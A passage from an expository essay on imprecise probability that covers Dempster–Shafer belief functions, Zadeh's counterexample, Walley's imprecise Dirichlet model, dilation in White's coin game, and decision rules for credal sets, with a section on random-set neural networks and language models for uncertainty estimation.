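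Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B).

The agent who gave rain in Lisbon a probability of 0.7 and rain in Oslo 0.6 has a credal set whose lower probabilities do not form a belief function. The lower probability of rain in both cities is 0.3, so a belief function would have to assign at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1 to rain in at least one of them. But the lower probability of that event is only 0.7, because the credal set includes the case where it rains in Oslo only when it also rains in Lisbon.

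Belief functions also do not distinguish Julie's tennis matches B and C on the result of one meeting, because in both cases all the mass is on the pair {Anna wins, Anna loses}. In match A, each result has a mass of 0.5.

Belief functions represent total ignorance very simply, by putting all the mass on the full set of outcomes. This works for the cube factory whether one describes the cubes by length or by volume. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single distribution cannot fully express such ignorance. They concede that a second-order distribution could deal with some of the problem, but object mainly that it takes too much computation.

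### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions that come from separate pieces of evidence. Multiply each mass in the first by each mass in the second, and give the product to the outcomes that the two sets have in common:

m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A) / (1 − K)

Here K, the conflict, is the sum of the products for pairs of sets that do not overlap. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products so they sum to 1.

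Suppose a second witness, who has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, says that the murderer was short, which fits John and Mary but not Peter. Her evidence puts 0.5 on {John, Mary} and 0.5 on all three suspects. The rule gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to John alone, 0.4 to {Peter, John}, 0.1 to {John, Mary} and 0.1 to all three. Neither witness singled John out, but the belief that he did it is now 0.4, which seems sensible.

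The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where the result seems absurd. Doctor A thinks that a patient has meningitis, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. Doctor B thinks it is concussion, with probability 0.99, or a brain tumour, with probability 0.01. The products are:

| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A: meningitis (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
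| A: tumour (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflict is 0.9999, and the only product left is the 0.0001 for a tumour. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if they had put the chance of a tumour at one in ten or one in a million.

Xu, Yang and Wang date Zadeh's criticism to 1979 and describe an extensive debate that followed. One defence is that the result comes from the doctors' zeros. Doctor A ruled out concussion and doctor B ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only disease that neither excluded. Ordinary probability also makes a tumour certain if someone starts with equal credences in the three diseases and treats the two opinions as independent evidence, with likelihoods proportional to the doctors' numbers.

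Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault was in Zadeh's model of the situation. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works out a similar model to Haenni's, in which the doctors consider different lists of diseases and the patient has a disease that at least one of them names. Dempster's rule then assigns 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", and the plausibility of a tumour is about 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and did not explain why the doctors' exact figures make no difference in the original.

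Pichon, Destercke and Burger point out that the rule assumes all sources to be truthful and relevant, and that people usually question its results when conflict is high. A user can build in some doubt beforehand by moving part of each source's mass to the full set, which is known as discounting. Moving just 1 percent of each doctor's mass is enough to bring the belief in a tumour down from 1 to about 0.015. Other theorists changed the rule itself. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several alternatives on a milder version of the example. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the full set, while the rule of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets involved. With Zadeh's original figures, the options come out like this:

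| Method | Belief in tumour | Plausibility of tumour | Where most of the mass goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 1 | Tumour |
| Dempster, after 1% doubt about each doctor | 0.015 | 0.020 | Half to meningitis, half to concussion |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 1 | All three diseases |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.020 | "Meningitis or concussion" |

The defenders are right that the result in the example comes from zeros that no sensible doctor would mean literally. But the user still has to decide how much doubt to add, or how much conflict is too much. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks whether it would be reasonable to accept a result when the conflict is 0.6999 and reject it at 0.7001. The theory gives no rule for choosing such a threshold. In this example, adding 1 percent doubt instead of none changes the diagnosis.

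### Holding beliefs and placing bets

The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets thought that people need two different representations, one for holding beliefs and one for betting. A person should keep her beliefs as masses for as long as she is only collecting evidence. When she has to choose, she should turn them into a single probability function and maximise expected utility. Smets called its values pignistic probabilities, from the Latin for a wager. To calculate them, divide each mass equally among the outcomes in its set:

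BetP(x) = sum of m(A) / |A| over all sets A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. For the masses of 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on {a, b, c}:

BetP(a) = 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.73

BetP(b) = BetP(c) = 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13

These are also the coordinates of the center of the credal set, a triangle whose corners each give all of the undivided 0.4 to a, b or c.

When the agent learns something, updating at one level can give a different result from updating at the other. Suppose she finds out that c is false. The 0.4 now belongs to {a, b}, so her betting probability for a becomes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If she had kept only the betting probabilities and updated them in the usual way, she would have got 0.73/0.87, or about 0.85.

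Equal division applies the principle of indifference, so it has the same weakness. If someone splits c into two outcomes, c₁ and c₂, the 0.4 is divided among four outcomes instead of three, and the betting probability of a falls from 0.73 to 0.70. The ranges for a and b do not change. Smets's method therefore still has an arbitrary step, but only at the moment of choice. His agent also does not make the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn, because her betting probability is 1/3 for each colour, which makes her indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

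Smets also proposed leaving the conflict on the empty set, as a sign that the truth may not be on the list. For Zadeh's patient, the empty set would hold 0.9999 of the mass, which would suggest that the disease is none of the three. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) objects that this only postpones the problem. Betting probabilities have to add up to 1, so the agent must divide the remaining mass by 1 − 0.9999 before betting, and she will then bet on a tumour as if it were certain.

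### Possibility measures

Zadeh had his own alternative to probability, which he proposed shortly after Shafer's book appeared. A possibility measure gives each outcome a number from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get 1. The possibility of an event is the highest number among its outcomes:

Π(A) = the largest π(x) for any x in A.

The companion measure, necessity, is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). It is high when everything outside A is close to impossible.

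When the sets that carry mass are nested, each inside the next, plausibility is a possibility measure and belief is a necessity measure. The sets {a} and {a, b, c} are nested, so their masses give a possibility measure with π(a) = 1 and π(b) = π(c) = 0.4.

Possibility measures suit questions where it is easier to rule answers out than to divide 100 percent among them. Suppose all we know about an obscure chemist is that he published a paper in 1874. A birth in the 1870s is impossible, so it gets 0, and a birth in the 1790s is barely possible, say 0.1. The 1820s, 1830s and 1840s can all get 1, because nothing counts against any of them. If we then remember that we left out the 1810s, we can add them without lowering the other numbers. With probabilities, we would have to take the 1810s' share from the other decades. Possibility measures therefore have an advantage on open-ended questions,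 where nobody can list every answer in advance.

The drawback is that a possibility measure can't represent known odds. Either heads or tails must have a possibility of 1, and if the coin is fair, by symmetry both must. Each side then has a necessity of 0, so the range for heads is 0 to 1, the same as for a coin we know nothing about. For the same reason, a possibility measure can't distinguish Julie's match A from match B.

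### Random-set neural networks

An ordinary image classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Manchingal and colleagues' random-set network gives belief values to single classes and to some sets of classes. It recovers the masses from the beliefs by subtraction. For example, the mass on {cat, dog} is the belief in {cat, dog} minus the beliefs in {cat} and {dog}. The network predicts the class with the highest betting probability. The gap between that class's plausibility and its belief, which the researchers call the credal width, is meant to measure the network's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

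With 10 classes there are 1,023 non-empty sets, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet there are far too many to use, so the researchers choose sets of classes that look alike. They compress the features that a trained network extracts from each picture to three dimensions and draw an ellipsoid around 95 percent of each class. They then keep the sets whose ellipsoids overlap most, 20 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and 3,000 for ImageNet.

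In training, the target is 1 for every selected set that contains the true class and 0 for every other set. Extra penalties discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than 1.

These targets may not teach a network to express ignorance. Suppose it can't tell whether certain pictures show cats or dogs, and half of them show cats. The target for {cat} is 1 half the time, the target for {dog} is 1 the other half, and the target for {cat, dog} is always 1. The best outputs on average are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which leave no mass on the pair and give a width of zero. With a perfect fit, every output would be the ordinary probability that the set contains the true class, so any mass on sets of more than one class must come from an imperfect fit. Manchingal and colleagues write that the model is "unaware that it is learning for sets of outcomes".

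A poor fit may still be a useful warning if the fit is worse for unfamiliar pictures. The researchers tested this by showing the networks pictures from a different collection. The detection score below is the chance, in percent, that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 50 is no better than guessing. They compared the results with those of an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

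| Familiar / unfamiliar pictures | Average width, familiar | Average width, unfamiliar | Detection score, random-set | Detection score, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.007 | 0.260 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / scenery | 0.007 | 0.587 | 97.4 | 94.3 |
| ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 0.238 | 0.272 | 60.4 | 55.4 |

The width rises sharply in the first two tests and hardly at all in the third, which uses pictures selected to be difficult. The random-set network was also more accurate than the ensemble, at 93.5 versus 92.7 percent on CIFAR-10. However, the detection scores use the entropy of the betting probabilities, not the width. They show that training on sets can produce a better single probability function, but not that the sets are needed to report uncertainty.

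A newer version has had less success. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and tested whether it could detect items from classes left out of training. In the paper's tables, at least one other method scores higher on each of the nine standard datasets, though the difference is less than 0.2 points on three of them. The abstract nevertheless reports superior results. On a dataset of patents, the random-set method does slightly worse than guessing, while the best rival scores 70.8.

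### Random-set language models

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) extends the idea to language models, which write by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word). A model completing "Joe likes to play" might give baseball and basketball a probability of 0.5 each, either because it has evidence that Joe likes both equally or because it has no evidence about which one he likes. A belief function can separate the two cases by putting 0.5 on each sport in the first and all the mass on the pair in the second. Julie's matches A and B differ in the same way.

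A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 2 to the power of 32,000 subsets, so Mubashar and colleagues used only the single tokens and 8,000 clusters of tokens with similar internal representations. Typical clusters are "cattle, sheep", "shame, pity" and "maintain, retain, maintained, retained". Most have two to four members, and the largest has 162, mainly punctuation marks and symbols.

The researchers replaced the last layer of three small open-weight models from 2023 and fine-tuned them on two question-answering tasks. They gave the ordinary versions the same training. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the random-set versions were more accurate:

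| Model | Ordinary version | Random-set version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Phi-2 | 87.6% | 91.8% |

On CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage in their own words, the gains were smaller. The similarity between Llama 2's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.69 to 0.71. This gain depended on the number of clusters. Versions with 2,000, 4,000 and 16,000 clusters scored 0.66 to 0.68, below the ordinary model.

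To test whether the width reflects ignorance, Mubashar and colleagues gave Llama 2 mismatched material, such as a question about a different passage. On CoQA the average width rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the ordinary model's entropy also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90, so an ordinary probability function was about as useful for detecting the mismatch. On OBQA the width rose only from 0.00 to 0.02. They did not compare their method with other ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty because they considered those too different in kind.

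The choice of clusters may explain part of this. Mass on "maintain, retain" mostly reflects uncertainty about wording, but a model that lacks a fact must often choose between answers that don't resemble each other. If baseball and basketball fall into different clusters, the model cannot assign mass to exactly that pair. The training targets are also the same kind as those used for images. If half of the Joes in the training text play baseball and half play basketball, the best outputs are 0.5 for each sport, whether or not the model has any information about this particular Joe.

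## Learning from evidence with a set of probabilities

An agent with a credal set has to update it when evidence comes in. The standard method is to condition each probability function in the set separately on the evidence and to drop any function that gave the evidence a probability of zero.

Suppose a bettor's set for an untested coin contains three Beta distributions. She updates each Beta(a, b) as before, adding 1 to a for each head and 1 to b for each tail.

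| Starting distribution | Heads, before any tosses | After 6 heads in 10 | After 60 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Her range of probabilities for heads shrinks from 0.20–0.80 to 0.56–0.62. Supporters of credal sets want the range to behave this way, wide when she knows little and narrow when she knows a lot. But some sets never narrow, and some observations widen the range whatever their result.

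### A range that never narrows

The bettor had no evidence about the coin, so it is hard to say why her set should contain only those three distributions. On Joyce's view, it should contain every probability function that fits her evidence, including every Beta distribution. Her probabilities for heads then cover every value between 0 and 1.

After k heads in n tosses, Beta(a, b) gives heads a probability of

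(a + k) / (a + b + n).

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, a Beta(50, 950) prior gives heads a probability of 110 / 1,100 = 0.1, and a Beta(930, 70) prior gives it 990 / 1,100 = 0.9. More generally, after k heads in n tosses, a prior with a = r(s + n) − k, where s = a + b, gives exactly r for any r between 0 and 1, as long as s is large enough to keep a and b positive. So her range still covers everything between 0 and 1 after any finite run of tosses. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

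Every distribution in the set responds to the tosses. Beta(50, 950) starts with a mean of 0.05, and a million tosses with 60 percent heads would bring its mean very close to 0.6. But the set also contains distributions whose two parameters add up to trillions, and a million tosses would hardly move their means.

The problem also arises with distributions other than Beta distributions. Suppose an urn's marbles are either all green or half green, and the bettor's credence that they are all green covers the full range. Drawing ten green marbles in a row, with each put back after the draw, multiplies the odds of "all green" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A probability function in the set that began with odds of 1 to 1,024 is now at even odds, but one that began at 1 to a billion still gives "all green" a very low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the general case for two hypotheses.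 Rinard objects to the full range because of this failure to learn.

### Walley's repair

Walley was not troubled by inertia. He called full-range opinions "rather trivial models" and did not expect them to be very useful in practice. But he thought that opinions close to the full range could lead to reasonable conclusions, and in 1996 he published a way to build them, the imprecise Dirichlet model. (A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.)

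The model allows every starting credence t between 0 and 1 but gives them all the same total, s. For a coin, the set contains every Beta(st, s(1 − t)). After k heads in n tosses, such a distribution gives heads a probability of (k + st) / (n + s), so as t varies the range runs

from k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s).

If s is 2, six heads in ten tosses give a range from 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.5 to 0.667. It is as if the bettor had missed two earlier tosses and counted both as tails to get the lower number and both as heads to get the upper one. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

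| | No tosses | 6 heads in 10 | 60 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.545 to 0.636 | 0.594 to 0.604 |
| s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.588 to 0.608 |
| s = 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.300 to 0.800 | 0.545 to 0.636 |

The model also avoids a weakness of the principle of indifference. Suppose 6 of 10 marbles drawn from a bag are red. Someone who starts with a flat distribution gives red a probability of 7/12 on the next draw if she sorts marbles into red and other, but 7/13 if she sorts them into red, blue and other. Under Walley's model, the range for red is 0.5 to 0.667 either way.

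However, someone has to choose s, and nothing in the bettor's evidence favours 2 over 1 or 3. Walley's model avoids arbitrary endpoints by starting with the full range from 0 to 1 for the next toss, but its speed of learning, which s sets, is arbitrary. Still, Walley's bettor has to choose only the speed, while a bettor with a single Beta distribution also has to choose a starting credence. After 100 tosses, choosing 2 instead of 1 moves each end of the range by less than 0.01. But defenders of sharp credences can also say that their choice of starting distribution makes little difference after many tosses.

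The choice of s also commits the bettor to opinions she may not have noticed. The probability that the first two tosses match is

1 − 2st(1 − t) / (s + 1),

and its lowest value, at t = 1/2, is 2/3 when s = 2. So a bettor with no opinion about either toss is at least two-thirds confident that they will be the same. The reason is that her set leaves out distributions such as Beta(50, 50), on which the coin is probably close to fair and the chance of a match is about 0.505. Most coins are close to fair, so for an ordinary coin this is a poor description of what she knows.

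By Joyce's standard, she needs evidence to leave those distributions out, and she has none. She cannot learn if she keeps every distribution her evidence allows, so she has to exclude some for another reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Castro and Hart use this threat of inertia to argue against the view that the evidence alone should fix the set.

Another option is to keep the large set and change the updating rule. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, a 2022 paper by Seamus Bradley, proposes such a rule, as summarised on PhilArchive. The general idea is to drop functions that made the evidence extremely improbable, as well as those that made it impossible. For example, Beta(50, 950) gives a sequence with 60 heads in 100 tosses a probability about 10³⁹ times smaller than Beta(1, 1) does, so any reasonable cutoff would remove it. Bradley accepts that the new rule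 satisfies only a weaker standard of coherence. The agent also has to choose the cutoff, because her evidence does not supply it.

Lyon responds that someone with no evidence about a claim should have no credence in it, so she doesn't start with the full range of probabilities and can't get stuck there. But she needs a credence after she sees the first toss, and Lyon leaves open how a little evidence should shape it.

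### White's coin game

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a game in which a player's single probability widens into a range whatever the player sees. Topey retells it with two players in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Jack also knows whether some claim, p, is true, but Mark has no idea.

1. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell which side is heads.
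2. He writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. Mark knows that Jack is following this rule.
3. Jack tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

If p is true, "p" is on the heads side and the coin has landed heads. If p is false, "p" is on the tails side and the coin has landed tails. So Mark has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true.

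Now take a function in Mark's set that gives p a probability of x. Before the toss, there are four possibilities:

| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | "p" faces up: x/2 | "not p" faces up: (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | "not p" faces up: x/2 | "p" faces up: (1 − x)/2 |

The probability that "p" faces up is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. After Mark sees "p", the probability of heads is therefore (x/2) / (1/2) = x. If he had seen "not p", it would have been 1 − x.

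Mark's set contains functions with every value of x from 0 to 1, so his credence in heads, which was exactly 0.5, now covers that full range. The same would have happened if he had seen "not p". If his range for p had started at 0.2 to 0.8, his range for heads would have become 0.2 to 0.8 whichever he saw.

### When ranges dilate

White's game is a case of dilation. Formally, an experiment dilates an event E if, for every possible result H,

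lower P(E | H) < lower P(E) ≤ upper P(E) < upper P(E | H).

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their results, as Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, present them, concern whether the functions in a set treat E and H as correlated. An experiment dilates E if two conditions hold for every result H:

- Among the functions that give E its lowest probability beforehand, at least one treats H as evidence against E.
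- Among the functions that give E its highest probability beforehand, at least one treats H as evidence for E.

Mark's set meets both conditions. Every function in it gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the lowest and highest values are both 0.5. Seeing "p" is evidence for heads under functions with x above 0.5 and evidence against heads under functions with x below 0.5. The reverse holds for seeing "not p".

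Conversely, Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that if an experiment dilates E, any function that gives E its lowest probability after H must treat E and H as negatively correlated, and any function that gives E its highest probability after H must treat them as positively correlated. Dilation therefore cannot happen if every function in the set treats E and H as independent.

Some cases of dilation are easy to accept. Pedersen and Wheeler give an example from Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Each toss has a 0.5 probability of heads, and the probability of two heads can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If you learn that the second toss was heads, your probability that the first was heads is P(two heads) / 0.5, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone may have arranged for the tosses to match or to differ, and you don't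 know which.

### Why dilation looks irrational

White's game is harder to accept because Mark seems to have learned nothing about the toss. He had no idea whether p was true, so seeing "p" should not tell him how the coin landed. Van Fraassen's reflection principle strengthens this objection. It requires an agent who knows what credence she will have later to have that credence now. The principle was also a problem for Schoenfield's detective, who favoured the prisoner in cell 1 although she knew she would be undecided again the next day. There are exceptions for people who expect to forget things or reason badly, but Mark expects neither. He knows before the toss that his credence in heads will soon cover the full range, so by the principle it should cover the full range already, which is absurd because he knows the coin is fair.

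Topey lists five claims that cannot all be true:

- Before the toss, Mark's credence in p covers the full range.
- Before the toss, his credence in heads is 0.5.
- After the toss, his credences in p and in heads are the same.
- The toss does not change his credence in p.
- The toss does not change his credence in heads.

Nobody in this dispute denies that Mark's credence in heads should start at 0.5, or that his credences in p and heads must be the same once he knows that both are true or both are false. White rejects the assumption that Mark's credence in p should span the full range from 0 to 1. Since the same argument applies to any range, he concludes that Mark's credence in p should have been a single probability.

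Dilation also casts doubt on the idea that free evidence is worth having. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a sharp credence who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. She can always ignore the evidence, and sometimes it will improve her choice. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

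Suppose Mark follows the worst-case rule, and after the toss Jack offers him a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If Mark hasn't looked at the coin, the ticket is worth $50 under every function in his set, so he buys it and expects to gain $10. If he has looked, its lowest value across the set is $0, so he declines. Since he can foresee this, he should be willing to pay Jack almost $10 to keep the coin covered.

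Yet none of the functions in his set, used alone, would give him a reason to avoid looking. With x = 0.9, he would buy the ticket after seeing "p" and decline it after seeing "not p", for an expected gain of $25. With x = 0.5, looking makes no difference and he expects to gain $10. No value of x gives an expected gain below $10. The loss comes from the worst-case rule, under which he values the ticket using a low x after "p" and a high x after "not p".

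### Joyce: the two future opinions are different

Joyce denies that the toss should leave Mark's credence in heads unchanged. He holds that seeing "p" is highly relevant to heads, and that it is irrelevant only on functions with x exactly 0.5. Mark would be entitled to ignore what he saw if he had good reason to think p exactly as likely as not, but he has no idea how likely p is.

This is a good answer to the feeling that Mark has learned nothing. A person with a sharp credence of 0.9 in p would have to move from 0.5 to 0.9 for heads after seeing "p", and nobody considers this a defect of sharp credences. The abstract of Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum's *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015, PhilArchive) goes further, holding that the results of the game were bound to be counterintuitive because learning that one thing is true if and only if another is true produces surprising results anyway.

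Joyce replies to the argument from reflection that there is "no single belief state for heads that you will inhabit whatever you learn". The function that gives heads 0.9 after "p" comes from one that gave p 0.9, while the function that gives heads 0.9 after "not p" comes from one that gave p 0.1. The two future sets therefore differ, even though they give the same range for heads, so Joyce denies that Mark can foresee a single opinion to adopt now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes from the game that the range for heads leaves out part of Mark's opinion, and cites Bradley and Katie Steele in support.

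Topey objects that the two future sets differ only in how they connect heads with p, and that this difference should not matter to reflection. Suppose Mark can't remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda came, 0.7 that Becky came and 0.7 that Carl came. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow that Amanda and one of the other two either both came or both stayed away. The friend will name either Becky or Carl. On Topey's figures, Mark's credence that Amanda came will be 0.5 whichever one the friend names, so it should be 0.5 now. His two possible future opinions differ about Becky and Carl, but that difference doesn't justify staying at 0.3.

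Topey also argues that Joyce's reply has an odd consequence. After seeing "p", Mark must have the same attitude to heads as to p, and after seeing "not p", the same attitude to heads as to "not p". If his attitude to heads differs between the two cases, and the toss doesn't change his attitude to p or to "not p", then he must have had different attitudes to p and "not p" from the start, even though he had no evidence about either.

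Joyce's side can accept part of this. Although p and "not p" have the same range, a function that gives p 0.9 gives "not p" 0.1. It is less clear that Mark's attitudes to the two differ, because swapping p and "not p" throughout his original set would leave the set unchanged.

The dispute is partly about what reflection should require of someone with a credal set. Each function in Mark's set obeys reflection, because it gives "p" and "not p" equal chances of facing up, and the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. Only the ranges violate it. According to PhilArchive's summary of his manuscript, Giacomo Molinari compares two deference principles for sets and argues that an agent who is certain she will update by conditioning should defer to her future self under the stronger one. So an agent can give up reflection for ranges without giving up all deference.

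### Pedersen and Wheeler: build a different set

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. Joyce is right that heads and the face Mark sees are not independent, and White is right that seeing the face need not change Mark's credence in heads. Both can be true because independence splits into several notions when an agent has a set of probabilities:

- **Stochastic independence:** every function in the set gives "E and F" the probability of E multiplied by the probability of F.
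- **Epistemic irrelevance:** learning whether F is true leaves the range for E unchanged.
- **Epistemic independence:** each event is irrelevant to the other.

For a single probability function, F is irrelevant to E exactly when E is irrelevant to F, as long as neither event is certain or impossible. For a set, F can be irrelevant to E while E is relevant to F. Pedersen and Wheeler describe a set in which seeing the face leaves the probability of heads at 0.5, but learning that the coin landed heads would dilate the probability of seeing "p". They therefore deny that Mark has to use the set that dilates. If he judges that the face is irrelevant to heads, he should build this judgement into his set before updating.

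A drawback of the proposal is that it forces Mark's credence in p to 0.5. Once he has seen "p", he knows that heads and p are both true or both false, so a credence of 0.5 in heads means a credence of 0.5 in p. The proposal therefore has to reject one of Topey's five claims, that the toss leaves Mark's credence in p unchanged. He would go from having no idea about p to a sharp 0.5, whether he saw "p" or "not p". Reflection then requires him to start at 0.5, which is the conclusion White wanted.

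Pedersen and Wheeler describe a series of bets to show that staying at 0.5 is safe. The claim p is now that a second coin, with an unknown chance β of heads, has landed heads. Whenever the two coins match, you guess whether they are heads or tails, and win or lose €1. If you guess by tossing another fair coin, your expected gain is zero whatever β is. But this repeats Raiffa's argument about the urn, and it shows only that a random guess is a good hedge. If β is 0.3, someone who always guesses heads loses 40 cents per bet on average, so the probability of heads when the coins match is not 0.5.

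### Bradley and Steele: free evidence need not be refused

Bradley and Steele accept that Good's theorem on the value of free evidence does not carry over unchanged to agents with credal sets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they think part of it survives. They deny that such an agent has to refuse free evidence, and favour decision rules that sometimes permit her to refuse it but never require her to. Under such a rule, Mark may look at the coin and still buy the ticket, because buying it has the higher expected value under some of the probability functions in his set. The worst-case rule does not permit this, so a defender of credal sets who keeps that rule has to accept that Mark should sometimes pay to avoid free evidence.

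## Choosing with a set of probabilities

Bradley and Steele's defence of free evidence relies on decision rules that can permit several options at once. An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing, because the option with the highest expected value often differs from one probability function in the set to another. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Other theorists think a rule should only exclude options that are clearly worse and permit any of the rest.

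### Three permissive rules

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, compares the main proposals, including these three:

- **E-admissibility**, from Isaac Levi, permits an option if at least one function in the set gives it an expected value as high as any other option's.
- **Maximality**, from Peter Walley, permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the set.
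- **Interval dominance** permits an option unless some alternative's lowest expected value is above the option's highest.

Suppose a bettor's credal set gives rain tomorrow every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and she may choose one of five options:

| Option | Expected value | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if it rains | $30 to $70 | permits | permits | permits |
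| $100 if it stays dry | $30 to $70 | permits | permits | permits |
| $45 for certain | $45 | excludes | permits | permits |
| $100 if it rains, minus a $5 fee | $25 to $65 | excludes | excludes | permits |
| $20 for certain | $20 | excludes | excludes | excludes |

Whatever the probability of rain, one of the first two tickets is worth at least $50, so no function ranks the certain $45 first. Maximality still permits the $45, because neither ticket beats it under every function. But if the bettor can toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets, as Raiffa suggested for the urn, maximality excludes the $45 as well, because the toss is worth $50 under every function. Without the coin, the worst-case rule picks the $45, even though no function in the set ranks it first.

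Interval dominance permits the ticket with the fee even though the same ticket is available without one. Chandler proves that the other two rules and the worst-case rule never permit an option when another does better in every state of the world. But interval dominance is easy to compute because it needs only two numbers for each option, and some methods for language models use it to decide when to commit to an answer.

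All three rules leave the bettor free to take either ticket. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that theorists wanted this result, since they adopted sets partly to represent agents who can't compare their options.

### Elga's two bets

Series of choices are a more serious problem. Elga imagines that someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. You know from the start that both offers are coming, your opinion of H will not change in between, and you care only about money. If x is your credence in H, the bets look like this:

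| | H is true | H is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25x |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | 25x − 10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | 5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The expected values of the two bets add up to $5 whatever x is, so at least one of them is positive. Bet A is worth taking if x is below 0.6, and bet B is worth taking if x is above 0.4. A person with a sharp credence who maximises expected value will therefore never refuse both.

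Suppose that your probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Refusing a bet is worth $0. Applied to one bet at a time, each of the three rules permits you to refuse bet A and then bet B. If you refuse both, you get nothing, when accepting both would have earned you $5 for certain.

A narrower range would not prevent this, because Elga can adjust the bets. For a range of 0.45 to 0.55, he could use a pair of bets that each win $52 or lose $48.

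The problem arises only because the bets come one at a time. If you had to choose once among the four rows of the table, all three rules would exclude "neither", because "both" is worth $5 more under every function. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would also avoid "neither" when the bets come in sequence. He admits he has no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine someone who fully understands the set-up and turns down both bets.

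### The escapes that Elga considers

A defender of credal sets could adopt a stricter rule, such as acting on the midpoint of the range. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, you would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, as if your credence were 0.45. Elga replies that if your evidence is too poor to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too poor to support a price of exactly $45.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga adds, crediting Sarah Moss, that the midpoint rule can lead to betting that fits no sharp credence. The football pundits illustrate this. On each panel, the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win each ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, so each had a midpoint of 0.35. Someone following the rule would put a value of $35 on a ticket that pays $100 if a given result occurs. They would therefore value a set of three tickets, one for each result,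 at $105, even though the set pays exactly $100.

Elga then looks for rules that forbid refusing both bets but still let you refuse bet B when it is the only offer. He finds three:

- **Narrowing.** Your choices change your range. If you refuse bet A, your range for H narrows to 0.6 to 0.8, and you then accept bet B. Elga objects that choices are not evidence. Someone undecided about rain who puts on a poncho would have to become confident of rain, and if she had put on a suede jacket, she would have had to become confident of dry weather.
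- **Planning.** When you refuse bet A, you also form a plan to accept bet B, and you must then keep to the plan.
- **Judging sequences.** Each refusal is permissible by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

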